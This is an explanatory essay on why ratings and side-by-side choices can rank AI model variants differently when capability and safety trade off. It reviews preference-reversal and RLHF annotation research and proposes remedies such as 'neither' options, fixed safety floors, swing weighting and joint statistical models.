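1. An evaluator who sees one variant alone often can't tell whether its figures are good.
2. Seeing the other variant supplies some of the missing information.
3. People judge better when they have more of the relevant information.
4. A release decision is itself a choice between variants, so the evaluation should take the same form.

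A hiring experiment provides good evidence that seeing options together can improve decisions. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman recruited 654 students for the experiment, which they reported in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2012 working paper, published in *Management Science* in 2016). Of these students, 180 played employees and did two rounds of either a maths task or a word-search puzzle, and 554, including 80 of the employees, played employers. Each employer saw the gender and first-round score of either one candidate or two, and earned $1 for every correct answer that the person they hired gave in the second round. Employers could instead hire someone at random from a pool with an average first-round score of 10. The candidates they saw had scored 9 or 10, and each pair was a man and a woman with different scores.

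These are the results for the maths task when the woman had the higher score:

| | Hired by employers who saw one candidate | Hired by employers who saw both |
|---|---|---|
| **Man who scored 9** | 65% | 3% |
| **Woman who scored 10** | 44% | 57% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who saw candidates separately hired the weaker one, compared with 8% of those who saw two together. Part of this drop occurs because employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, so picking at random would have led them to hire the weaker one a third of the time instead of half. But 8% is far below a third, while 51% is about what random picking would produce.

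Gender was a poor reason to hire someone in this experiment, because men and women did not differ significantly on either task and first-round scores predicted second-round scores equally well for both. Yet employers who saw one candidate hired 66% of those who fitted the stereotype (men for maths, women for the puzzle). Among employers who saw two, 32% picked the candidate who fitted the stereotype and 31% picked the other. The evidence that scores gained influence is stronger than the evidence that gender lost influence, because only the change for scores remained significant when the researchers tested both changes in the same statistical model.

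The experiment is stronger evidence for showing options together than for making people choose between them. Every employer made a choice, whether they saw one candidate or two, so only the presentation changed. An evaluator who rates A and B side by side gets the same extra information and avoids any distortion that comes from having to pick one.

The hiring task also had a right answer, which was to hire whoever would solve more problems. In a further experiment, 110 employers learned a candidate's second-round score before deciding, and gender then made little difference. This suggests that the other employers had misjudged the candidates' ability and didn't simply dislike hiring women for maths. Comparing two candidates corrected a factual mistake. An evaluator torn between A and B may have the facts right and still not know how much coding ability 4 points of refusals are worth. The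 hiring experiments don't show that comparing helps people settle that kind of question.

Information about a rival model is not always relevant, either. A's 94% refusal rate looks poor next to B's 98% but would look excellent next to 85%, although A would do the same harm in both cases. Research on distinction bias suggests that comparison can also exaggerate differences that users would barely notice.

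Finally, a release committee can usually also delay, restrict access or release neither variant. In Bohnet and colleagues' study, 37% of employers who saw two candidates rejected both and took someone from the pool. A forced choice between A and B would not show how many evaluators wanted to reject both variants.

### The case for the rating

The argument for counting the rating is that someone who works with A usually doesn't see what B would have answered, so rating A alone is closer to that person's situation than comparing the two. But an evaluator who only reads a card of figures isn't in the user's situation either. A score from someone who has worked with A for a week may predict satisfaction, while a score from someone who has only read "refuses 94%" may just show that they don't know whether 94% is good. User satisfaction also doesn't account for the harm users do to other people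 with the model's help.

People can also neglect the less prominent attribute when they choose, and they might give it more weight when they rate. But nobody has shown which weight is correct. In the road safety problem, choosing and matching implied different prices for preventing a casualty, and we can't tell from the difference which price was right. Choices may give safety too much weight, or the other procedures may give it too little.

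The best argument for ratings is that evaluators cannot use a forced choice to say that both variants are unsafe. For example, clinicians who saw two dangerous ECG readings could fail both in their ratings but still had to choose one as better.

However, a low rating expresses that view only if everyone uses the scale the same way. One person's 4 out of 10 could mean "unacceptable" and another's "below average". Asking evaluators directly whether each variant is acceptable avoids most of this problem, and they can answer that question alongside a choice. The argument therefore shows that developers need an absolute judgement of each variant, but not that the variant with the higher average rating should win.

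### Sunstein's answer

Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable in general. People can give characteristics that are hard to judge too little weight in separate evaluation and too much in joint evaluation. A seller can exploit both weaknesses by deciding what buyers see and what they can compare it with.

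Sunstein concludes that the right procedure depends on the goal, a view he repeats in *Deciding Inconsistently* (2023). For instance, preventing discrimination may call for a different procedure than making consumers happier. He thinks a "global" evaluation, which considers everything relevant, is better than either procedure but often not feasible.

Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) summarises two examples that show why the goal matters. In the first, people who see only one package value ten good baseball cards more highly than ten such cards plus three mediocre ones, while people who see both packages prefer the larger one. Joint evaluation is clearly better here, since a buyer can throw the extra cards away. In the second, which comes from Lowenthal, one candidate for Congress offers more jobs and the other has a clean record. No similar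 argument shows whether the separate or the joint verdict on the candidates is mistaken, because that depends on what voters want from a member of Congress.

A and B are more like the candidates than the baseball cards, because each variant is better at something. If a developer wants to know which variant will please programmers who use only one, a small coding advantage that people notice only when comparing the two deserves little weight. If the goal is to limit harm to other people, the safety difference matters even if nobody notices it when seeing only one variant.

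The weakness of this answer is that a committee may have several goals or disagree about them. It could also look at the results and then adopt whichever goal favours the variant it already prefers. Sunstein's approach is a safeguard only if the committee states its goal, and the procedure that follows from it, before anyone sees the ratings or choices.

### When there may be no preference to recover

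These arguments all assume that the evaluator already has a preference and that one procedure may measure it better than the other. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no complete order of preference until they face a question, when they build one from whatever considerations seem relevant. If so, the pan balance in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* is the wrong comparison, because the evaluator may have no preference between A and B until someone asks for one.

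For example, an evaluator rating A may think about the programming it could do. When the same person has to choose, seeing 94% next to 98% may make them think of misuse. Both answers are sincere, so it makes no sense to ask which one reveals what the person wanted all along.

Some answers are still better than others. An evaluator who misread the refusal rate or forgot that the model was for public release would want to correct their answer. Some preferences also stay the same under almost any form of question, such as a preference for a variant that is better at everything. But if several answers remain defensible, the developer has to choose a procedure based on its consequences rather than its accuracy.

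Reflection may not settle whether the rating or the choice should count. When Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed people about their contradictory answers, most changed one answer. These people may have discovered what they wanted, or formed a new preference in response to the pressure.

### Four kinds of response

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the data developers use to train language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model training described in the first section. The paper, which has also circulated as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divides annotators' responses into four kinds.

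| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitude** | The annotator has no opinion but answers anyway | Scores vary widely when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| **Constructed preference** | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording | Ask the question more carefully and interpret the answer with caution |
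| **Measurement artefact** | The annotator misreads the item or misunderstands the task | Illogical scores, such as 91 out of 100 for an answer that only repeats the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| **Genuine preference** | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Scores stay fairly stable over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, the paper proposes four tests of consistency: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. The paper's lightest version repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items. In its worked example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

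Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures cover only answers that were scored inconsistently, so they don't show how common each kind is overall. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so it is unsurprising that they counted every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

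Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cannot detect when annotators understand a term differently. Two annotators may each give perfectly stable answers while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Finding these differences requires other methods, such as interviews.

Suppose an evaluator rates model A higher but chooses model B, and repeats this reversal a week later. Both answers are stable, so each looks genuine by itself. Repeating the questions can help a developer remove careless answers from both procedures, but it can't show whether a stable rating or a stable choice should count.

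### Whether filtering removes noise or people

Discarding inconsistent annotators can change the conclusions about safety drawn from a dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on data from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. The ratings were of single requests, not model variants. For each request, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled the request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

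The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. Labels flipped for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28 out of 150, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may include flips from keeping the less consistent half as well as flips from the filter itself. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, so it's also possible that the analysis covered fewer than 150 requests.

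Flips would probably be rarer in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues selected borderline requests, where one or two votes can decide the label. The filter was also drastic, removing half of the annotators, although the paper's discussion describes it as removing only the most inconsistent ones.

The measure of inconsistency matters even more. It takes the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divides it by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. It does not record whether people changed their answer to a repeated question. An annotator who rates every request about child harm roughly 90 and every request about privacy roughly 20 has a ratio close to 0, which counts as very consistent. Another annotator who judges each request on its details and gives scores from 10 to 90 within both themes has a ratio of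 about 1, which counts as no better than random. Yet requests within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so the second annotator may be the more careful one.

The more consistent half of annotators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, so treating all annotators alike gives unstable, permissive ratings too much influence. But there are at least two other explanations. People who answer partly at random have average ratings closer to the middle of the scale, so they would look permissive if careful annotators averaged above 50. Filtering for consistency may also have removed people who sincerely consider many of the requests harmless.

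Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same data as information about people's values. They found that annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency. So the filter probably doesn't single out one demographic group, but it could still remove a point of view.

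Asking the excluded annotators the same questions again would help distinguish between these explanations. The filter removed opinions if they give low scores again, and noise if their scores vary unpredictably. Until someone does this, we know that filtering flips labels but not whether it makes them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves models trained on the data.

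A developer who compares A and B faces the same risk if they discard everyone whose ratings and choices conflict. Under the weighting model described earlier, the two variants are nearly balanced for these evaluators, so the developer would lose the people who found the trade-off difficult. Most of those who remain would strongly prefer either safety or capability.

### Matching the procedure to the purpose

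Neither the rating nor the choice should always take precedence, so the developer should decide what the result is for. The decision is easiest when there is a safety threshold. A variant that misses the required refusal rate fails, even if it was rated highly or preferred over its rival. The developer can correct the procedure by setting such a threshold or by stating explicit weights for safety and capability.

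For a release decision, the evaluator needs to see both variants and should be able to reject both. If side-by-side ratings agree with the choice, the committee has good reason to follow the choice. If the evaluator still rates A higher but chooses B, the committee should ask whether B's safety advantage is worth the lost capability or is merely easier to defend.

Neither ratings nor choices are a neutral source of training data. In Bansal, Dang and Grover's study, systems tended to do relatively better when evaluated with the same kind of feedback used to build them. Choices suit methods that learn which of two outputs is better, but a model that learns only from choices can be rewarded for a harmful answer if the alternative was more harmful. An absolute judgement of each output guards against this.

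The table applies these arguments. Its recommendations are inferences, since no study has tested them on whole model variants.

| Purpose | Procedure to act on | Main reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release one variant** | A side-by-side choice that allows "neither", with joint ratings as a check | The committee must compare the variants and needs both sets of figures | The choice may give too much weight to whichever attribute is easiest to defend |
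| **Predict user satisfaction** | Ratings from separate groups of people who have each used one variant for real work | Most users will experience one variant, not the contrast between two | Users may not notice rare failures or harm to other people |
| **Collect training data** | Choices between outputs for the same prompt, plus an acceptability judgement of each output | Choices show which output is better, and the extra judgement shows whether either is good enough | The trained model may look better only under the kind of feedback it learned from |
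| **Apply a safety threshold** | A separate pass-or-fail judgement of each variant against a standard fixed in advance | The safer of two variants may still be unsafe | A badly chosen standard or test can pass a dangerous variant |

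## Correcting the inconsistency

A developer can reduce conflicts between ratings and choices by changing the questions, the rule that turns answers into a decision, or the statistics. Changing the questions is usually easiest. No study appears to have tested these corrections on whole model variants with stated capability and safety figures, so the evidence comes from studies of single outputs and gambles, and from simulations.

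### Allowing "tie" and "neither"

The easiest correction is to add two answers to the choice, "no preference" and "neither is acceptable". Evaluators who see no difference then don't have to pick a winner at random, and those who object to both variants can reject both. This removes conflicts that come from forcing a choice, but it doesn't help when an evaluator gives safety more weight when choosing than when rating, because that person really does prefer B at that moment.

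A draw between two models may not mean that they are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Ranking systems usually treat a draw as a sign of equal quality and move the two models' estimated strengths closer together. Ignoring draws when updating these estimates made predictions of later votes more accurate, by a relative 0.5% to 3% depending on the ranking system. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but closely ranked models did not draw noticeably more often than others.

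A tie between variants A and B may mean that the prompt was too easy to separate them. A developer who counts it as half a win for each would make the variants look more alike than they are. It is safer to report ties separately and check whether they cluster on easy prompts.

"Neither" answers are hard to compare over time because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between models whose versions stayed fixed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet this drift in absolute judgement did not extend to relative judgement in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner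 showed no trend.

At that rate, a pair of variants tested in July would receive about 10 points more "neither" verdicts than an identical pair tested in January. A developer can correct for this by including a pair of older, unchanged models in every round. If "neither" verdicts on the reference pair rise from 15% to 24%, the developer subtracts 9 points from the July result. Chen and colleagues tested a similar adjustment. They corrected each model's trend using the trend in other models' pairs, and the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They could not read the prompts, which may also have become harder in ways their controls missed.

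### Reference values and separate scores

Showing the range of results among comparable models helps people judge figures that are hard to judge alone. Hsee's experiment with CD players is good evidence for this, because the reversal disappeared when students learned the usual range of sound distortion. A developer can choose a flattering range, but choosing the comparison models before testing and showing the same range in every task prevents this. Even then, a range doesn't stop people from giving the prominent attribute extra weight when they choose between models.

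A developer can also ask evaluators to score capability and safety separately before they choose, which should make it harder to overlook either one. Analysing each answer separately helped some language-model judges, but the evidence from people is weaker. In *Are preference reversals reduced when made explicit?*, Ordóñez, Mellers and colleagues (1995) had people answer two types of question about each pair of gambles before moving to the next pair, and this reduced reversals only slightly.

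Adding money had a much larger effect. In another condition, the researchers picked one pair at random and checked whether the participant's two answers agreed. If they did, the participant could play the preferred gamble for real money; if not, the experimenter picked the gamble. Systematic reversals disappeared for two of the three combinations of tasks but continued, less often, between attractiveness ratings and selling prices.

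But the payment rewarded agreement, and participants could reach it by changing whichever answer was easier to change. A developer who puts the scores and the choice on one page may also get matching answers without learning which one the evaluator would have given alone. Having a random group of evaluators do the two tasks on different days would show how much of the agreement comes from the page layout.

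Evaluators could go further and replace the scores with a ranking. In *Preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016) greatly reduced conflicts between choices and valuations of gambles by having people rank the gambles instead of pricing them. But a ranking is almost a choice already, and it can't show that every variant is unsafe, so evaluators would still need to judge whether each one is acceptable.

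### Asking evaluators to resolve the conflict

If a reversal is a mistake, evaluators should want to correct it once they see it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with rules of rational choice in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Participants first said which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The experiment also included control rules that were the opposite of the real ones, to identify people who would go along with anything the researchers suggested.

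In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data. In 468 cases, participants broke a real rule they had endorsed. They resolved 277 of these conflicts, 218 by changing the choice and 59 by dropping the rule. They broke control rules 124 times and resolved 69 of those conflicts, but only 25 by changing the choice. So participants were not simply obeying whichever rule appeared on the screen.

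But when Bayle and colleagues examined the six rules separately, participants were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases. One was transitivity, under which someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a third option should not affect which of two others someone prefers. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the second result, with smaller effects. The researchers suspect that people often don't recognise when they have broken a more complicated rule.

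*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar procedure with hypothetical retirement investments. After 596 students reconsidered their conflicting choices, their choices were more consistent with almost all of the rules. None of this work tested whether people want their ratings to agree with their choices. Evaluators may well endorse that rule because it is simple to understand, but researchers would have to ask them to find out.

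The evaluator would see a neutral message such as "You gave A 8 and B 7, then chose B." They could then change a score, change the choice, call the variants equal, or keep both answers and explain why, with these options shown in random order. The last option matters because an evaluator might consider A the better model but B the better one to release, in which case their answers would be consistent and the question badly worded.

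Evaluators may also change an answer to look consistent, or keep whichever answer is easier to defend. The developer should therefore save the original answers and have evaluators repeat the rating and forced-choice tasks a week later, in separate sessions. If an evaluator's rating and choice disagree in the same way again, the evaluator had not resolved the inconsistency.

### Setting a safety floor

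A committee can also leave the questions unchanged and decide in advance how to use the answers, so that it can't pick a rule that favors the variant it wanted.

The simplest rule is a minimum refusal rate. If variants must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, A fails and B passes. The weights don't affect this result because the committee applies them only to variants that have passed.

A large weight on safety can still let a model make up for poor safety with capability, which a floor prevents. With a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on capability, A would still beat B if it solved more than 86% of the coding problems, but it would fail the floor even if it solved all of them. A floor therefore suits harms that the committee would not accept in exchange for any amount of coding ability.

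Chance can decide whether a model passes when its result is close to the floor. If A's 94% comes from 500 harmful requests, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so its true refusal rate could be above 95%. The developer would need the same result on about 2,200 requests to rule that out. B's 98% has a margin of about 1.2 points on 500 requests, so B would pass even if the committee required the whole margin to lie above the floor.

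A developer could also meet the floor by training a model to refuse more requests of every kind. The committee can guard against this with a second limit, such as requiring that a model refuse no more than 3% of harmless requests. It must also set both numbers before testing. The same two variants would both pass a floor of 93% and both fail a floor of 99%, so a committee that sets the floor after seeing the results is choosing the winner.

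### Fixing the weights

If several variants pass, the committee can fix the weights on capability and safety in advance. The ranking of A and B reverses at a safety weight of 2/3, so a weight of 0.6 selects A and 0.75 selects B. Evaluators then don't have to give an overall verdict, which could change with the form of the question. But a formula leaves out anything that nobody measured, such as the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and it will apply even a badly chosen weight consistently.

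Importance ratings can't supply the weight, because they ignore how much the variants differ. Decision analysts use a method called swing weighting, which asks about the actual range of each metric. Suppose a committee has set no floor and is comparing six variants, including A and B. Their coding scores run from 60% to 80% and their refusal rates from 90% to 98%. The steps are:

1. Imagine a variant with the worst result on both metrics, which solves 60% of the problems and refuses 90% of harmful requests.
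2. Decide which improvement would be more valuable: raising coding to 80%, or raising refusals to 98%. Give the more valuable one 100 points.
3. Give the other improvement points in proportion. If it is worth four-fifths as much, it gets 80.
4. Give each variant a share of the points according to how far along each range it lies, and add them up.

If the committee gives refusals 100 points and coding 80, the results for A and B are:

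| | Coding, out of 80 | Refusals, out of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 78% and 94%** | 18/20 × 80 = 72 | 4/8 × 100 = 50 | 122 |
| **B: 70% and 98%** | 10/20 × 80 = 40 | 8/8 × 100 = 100 | 140 |

One percentage point of refusals is worth 100/8 = 12.5 points, and one percentage point of coding is worth 80/20 = 4. The formula used earlier then gives a safety weight of 12.5 / (12.5 + 4), or about 0.76. B stays ahead unless the committee gives the full coding improvement more than 125 points, so small disagreements about the points wouldn't change the result.

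The method fails if people assign points by general importance and ignore the range. Suppose the worst variant refused only 50% of harmful requests. The improvement from 50% to 98% is much larger than the one from 90% to 98%, so it should get more points relative to coding. If the committee still answers 100 and 80, A's total rises to about 164 while B's stays at 140. A then overtakes B because of an added variant that nobody would release.

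Swing weighting also relies on asking people what they value, so the form of its questions may affect the answers. The committee can check the weights with a matching question, by asking members how many percentage points of coding they would give up for 4 more percentage points of refusals. The swing-weighting points above imply an answer of 12.5. If members say only 5, they should revisit their answers before they see which variant benefits.

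### Weights that depend on the request

Using a single weight to balance helpfulness against safety treats a question about sorting a list the same way as one about explosives. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pragma-VL* that the right balance depends on the request, and they built this idea into the training of models that read images as well as text.

Six models wrote answers to questions about images. GPT-4o scored each answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. It also picked one of five pairs of weights, such as 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness when a request was mainly about getting help, or 0.5 for each when it was neutral. Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 2. The first wins by 2 to 0 when only helpfulness counts, and the second wins by 1 to 0.5 when the weights are equal. This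 reversal comes from a change in the request rather than a switch from ratings to forced choices.

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the two scores and the weighted total. On pairs of answers whose totals differed by at least 2 points, it picked the labelled winner 96.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a reward model that gave only one overall score. Since GPT-4o supplied the scores and weights behind those labels, the result shows how well the reward model learned GPT-4o's judgements, not whether people would accept them.

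The weights also reflect how consistent the scores were, as well as how much each quality mattered. GPT-4o judged each answer five times, and the method tends to give more weight to the quality with more consistent scores. If the harmlessness scores were more consistent than the helpfulness scores, harmlessness could gain weight even on a request where it mattered little.

A release committee could borrow the basic idea by setting one weight for ordinary coding requests and another for requests about computer security. It would need to fix both the weights and the categories in advance, because moving a few prompts between categories could change which model wins.

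### A joint model of ratings and choices

When a developer has already collected both ratings and choices, a statistical model can estimate how much weight safety received in each. The model assumes that evaluators look at the same figures in both tasks but may combine them differently. Let w_R be the weight on safety in ratings and w_C the weight in choices. An evaluator's score for a variant is

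score = a + b × [w_R × safety + (1 − w_R) × capability] + noise,

where a allows some evaluators to be more generous than others and b is the number of points on the rating scale that one unit of value is worth. For choices, let p be the probability of choosing B over A. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × [w_C × (B's safety − A's safety) + (1 − w_C) × (B's capability − A's capability)].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, where each variant's strength depends on its capability and safety figures. A larger k means choices follow the figures more reliably.

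Suppose the ratings use a 100-point scale and the estimates are b = 2.5, w_R = 0.6, k = 0.6 and w_C = 0.75. A's expected score is then 2 points higher than B's. In choices, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.6 × (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8) = 0.6, so evaluators choose B about 65% of the time, even though they rate A higher on average.

To test whether the weights are equal, the developer fits the model twice, once with a single shared weight and once with separate weights. A computer reports the log-likelihood of each version, which measures how well it fits the data. If the log-likelihood is −1,246.5 with one weight and −1,240.0 with two, the test statistic is

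2 × (1,246.5 − 1,240.0) = 13.

If the weights were equal, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the developer would conclude from such a value that they differ. This test understates the uncertainty because answers from the same person are related. A better method is to resample evaluators repeatedly, keeping each person's answers together, and measure how much w_C − w_R varies.

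The test must allow b and k to differ, because ratings and choices use different scales and may be noisy to different degrees. Directly comparing how strongly each responds to safety would therefore be meaningless. The data must also include several pairs with different trade-offs. The weights can't be estimated from A and B alone, because many combinations of weight and noise would produce the same 65%.

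Some evidence supports the idea that choices and ratings draw on the same values but weight them differently. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and rate their attractiveness. The attribute people considered more important affected choices more than ratings. The researchers could explain the reversals between choices and ratings by changing only the weights or the strategy for combining attributes, while keeping the value of each attribute constant. This study is closer to the case of A and B than experiments with gambles are, because apartments involve no chance and the study used ratings instead of prices.

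The estimated weights can still differ between ratings and choices even if evaluators apply the same weights in both. If evaluators don't value every percentage point of refusals equally, the formula will fit badly, and the misfit may affect ratings and choices differently. The developer can check for this by replacing refusal rates with the logarithm of failure rates and seeing whether the gap between the weights remains. If the evaluators include both safety specialists and programmers, each group needs its own weights.

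The model can also include a third weight, for ratings that evaluators give while seeing both variants. The closer this weight is to w_C, the more of the shift comes from seeing the variants together rather than from having to choose.

If the weights differ, the developer should publish a ranking under each set of weights instead of averaging them. The table adds two fictional variants to A and B.

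| Variant | Coding | Refusals | Value and rank with the rating weight, 0.6 | Value and rank with the choice weight, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 74% | 97% | 87.8 (1st) | 91.3 (1st) |
| **A** | 78% | 94% | 87.6 (2nd) | 90.0 (3rd) |
| **B** | 70% | 98% | 86.8 (3rd) | 91.0 (2nd) |
| **C** | 66% | 95% | 83.4 (4th) | 87.8 (4th) |

A and B change places, but D comes first and C last either way, so a committee choosing among all four would not need to decide whether ratings or choices are the better guide. If D were unavailable, the decision between A and B would depend entirely on that question. The margins between the top three are small, so the developer should also report how often each variant comes first when the model is refitted to resampled data.

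Failing to detect a difference in the weights doesn't prove they are equal, especially in a small study. Reporting the plausible range of w_C − w_R lets readers see whether the difference could be large enough to change the order.

### Flipping choices that contradict the scores

Elhassan and colleagues correct their ranking of medical models by changing the clinicians' choices. If a clinician chose one answer but scored the other higher on either harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers record the other answer as the winner. They then recalculate the Bradley-Terry strengths.

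The rule would flip only about 315 of the 5,168 comparisons that had scores (6.1%), even if the contradictions on harmlessness (4.0%) and accuracy (2.1%) never overlapped. The researchers collected 26,804 choices in all, so if they used every choice to build the ranking, the rule would flip about 1.2% of them.

That could be enough to change the order of close rivals. GPT-OSS would win only about 52% of direct comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so just over 2 net flips per 100 comparisons would put Gemini ahead. Huang and colleagues (2026), whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. But GPT-OSS would beat GPT-4o, the lowest-ranked model, about 82% of the time, so drawing them level would take 32 net flips per 100. The average flip rate is too low for that, though contradictions may be more common for some models than for others.

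Elhassan and colleagues report that the correction materially changed the order and moved up several models that were more conservative. They acknowledge that the differences in test cases may explain part of the change. They also describe the rule in two ways. In the methods section, it compares the two answers' scores, but in the caption to the adjusted ranking, it applies when clinicians explicitly flagged an answer as unsafe or inaccurate. If a clinician chose an answer scored +1 over one scored +2, the choice would flip under the first version but probably not under the second.

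A more serious flaw is that the rule reverses every choice when the two criteria conflict. Suppose one answer scores 2 for harmlessness and 1 for accuracy, and the other scores 1 and 2. Whichever answer the clinician picks, the other scores higher on one criterion, so the rule flips the choice.

The same rule would reverse every choice between A and B if capability and safety were the two criteria. If 70 of 100 evaluators chose B, the corrected data would show A winning 70 to 30. Using safety as the only criterion would avoid this, but it would change every choice of A to B, so there would be no reason to ask evaluators to choose.

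A more defensible version would flip a choice only when the rejected answer scored higher on one criterion and no lower on the other. Even then, flipping the choice means assuming that the scores are right and the choice is wrong. That is doubtful for accuracy, because the clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness. The rule also doesn't help when both answers are dangerous, since one of them still wins. The paper's better recommendation is to publish the share of answers that failed each safety criterion beside the preference ranking. Readers can then see both results, whereas a corrected ranking mixes preference with safety and doesn't measure either one.

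### Dividing a budget between ratings and comparisons

The most demanding approach chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents such a method for choosing a few items from a large pool, such as the best 2 of 40 checkpoints. It divides a fixed budget between thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons. A comparison uses more of the budget than a rating but separates similar items better. The method mainly addresses noise and wasted effort.

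The method assumes that each item i has one hidden utility, θ_i. If θ₀ is the utility an item needs for a thumbs-up to be as likely as a thumbs-down, the probabilities are

P(thumbs-up for i) = Φ(β₀(θ_i − θ₀)),

P(i beats j) = Φ(β₁(θ_i − θ_j)).

Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1, and β₀ and β₁ set the precision of ratings and comparisons. After each answer, the method updates its utility estimates and selects the question that should most reduce the risk of choosing the wrong items, relative to the cost of asking.

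Goldberger and Rudi tested the combined method on simulated evaluators, who were right 75% of the time when rating and 85% when comparing. The pools had 10 to 160 items, and the budget was enough for four ratings per item. In their illustrated example, the method used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, then moved to comparisons between items near the cutoff. They measured how much less valuable the selected items were than the true best ones. This shortfall was 1.34 to 15.9 times as large with ratings alone as with the combined method.

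Comparisons alone did about as well as the combination when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When it cost three times as much, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the combination. Simply splitting the budget evenly between ratings and comparisons came close to the full method in some settings, but the full method did better in 22 of 24.

The method depends on θ being the same in both equations. The researchers cite earlier work in which a single utility fitted human data well once ratings and comparisons were allowed to differ in precision. But if evaluators systematically rate A higher and choose B, the ratings imply that θ_A is greater than θ_B while the comparisons imply the opposite, and the method would treat this conflict as noise.

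Suppose evaluators favour capability when rating 40 checkpoints and safety when comparing them. The early ratings would put many of the safest checkpoints far below the cutoff, where they would receive few comparisons. The final selection would then depend on how much of the budget went to each kind of question, and therefore on their prices. If comparisons became cheaper, a different checkpoint could win without any evaluator changing their mind. The proof that the shortfall shrinks to zero as the budget grows also assumes a single utility.

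Their robustness tests don't cover this case, because ratings and comparisons followed the same underlying utility in every test. The tests simulated evaluators with different accuracies and standards, and gave the method wrong assumptions about both. In 16 of 18 tests, the shortfall changed by between −9% and 27%. It rose by 41% and 74% in the other two, where evaluators were much more accurate than the method assumed.

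Before relying on this method, a developer could run a small pilot and use the joint model to check whether evaluators weigh capability and safety the same way in both questions. If they don't, evaluators could use thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to say whether a checkpoint meets a fixed safety standard, then compare the checkpoints that pass. This plan doesn't require both answers to measure the same thing.

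### What a report should disclose

A report on a comparison of model variants should include:

- **The questions:** their exact wording, the purpose evaluators had in mind, whether they saw the variants separately or together, and whether they could answer "tie" or "neither".
- **The evaluators:** how many took part, their expertise, when they gave their answers, and the version and instructions of any language model used as a judge.
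- **The metrics:** the number of test cases and margin of error for each figure, the rate of mistaken refusals, and the reference values that evaluators saw.
- **The decision rule:** any safety floor and weights, who set them, and whether they did so before seeing the results.
- **Both sets of results:** the rankings from ratings and from choices, the number of reversals in each direction, ties, "neither" verdicts and repeat disagreement.
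- **Safety failures:** the failure rate for each criterion and type of request, separate from any preference score.
- **Corrections:** how many answers the researchers excluded or flipped, how many the evaluators revised, and the ranking before and after each change.
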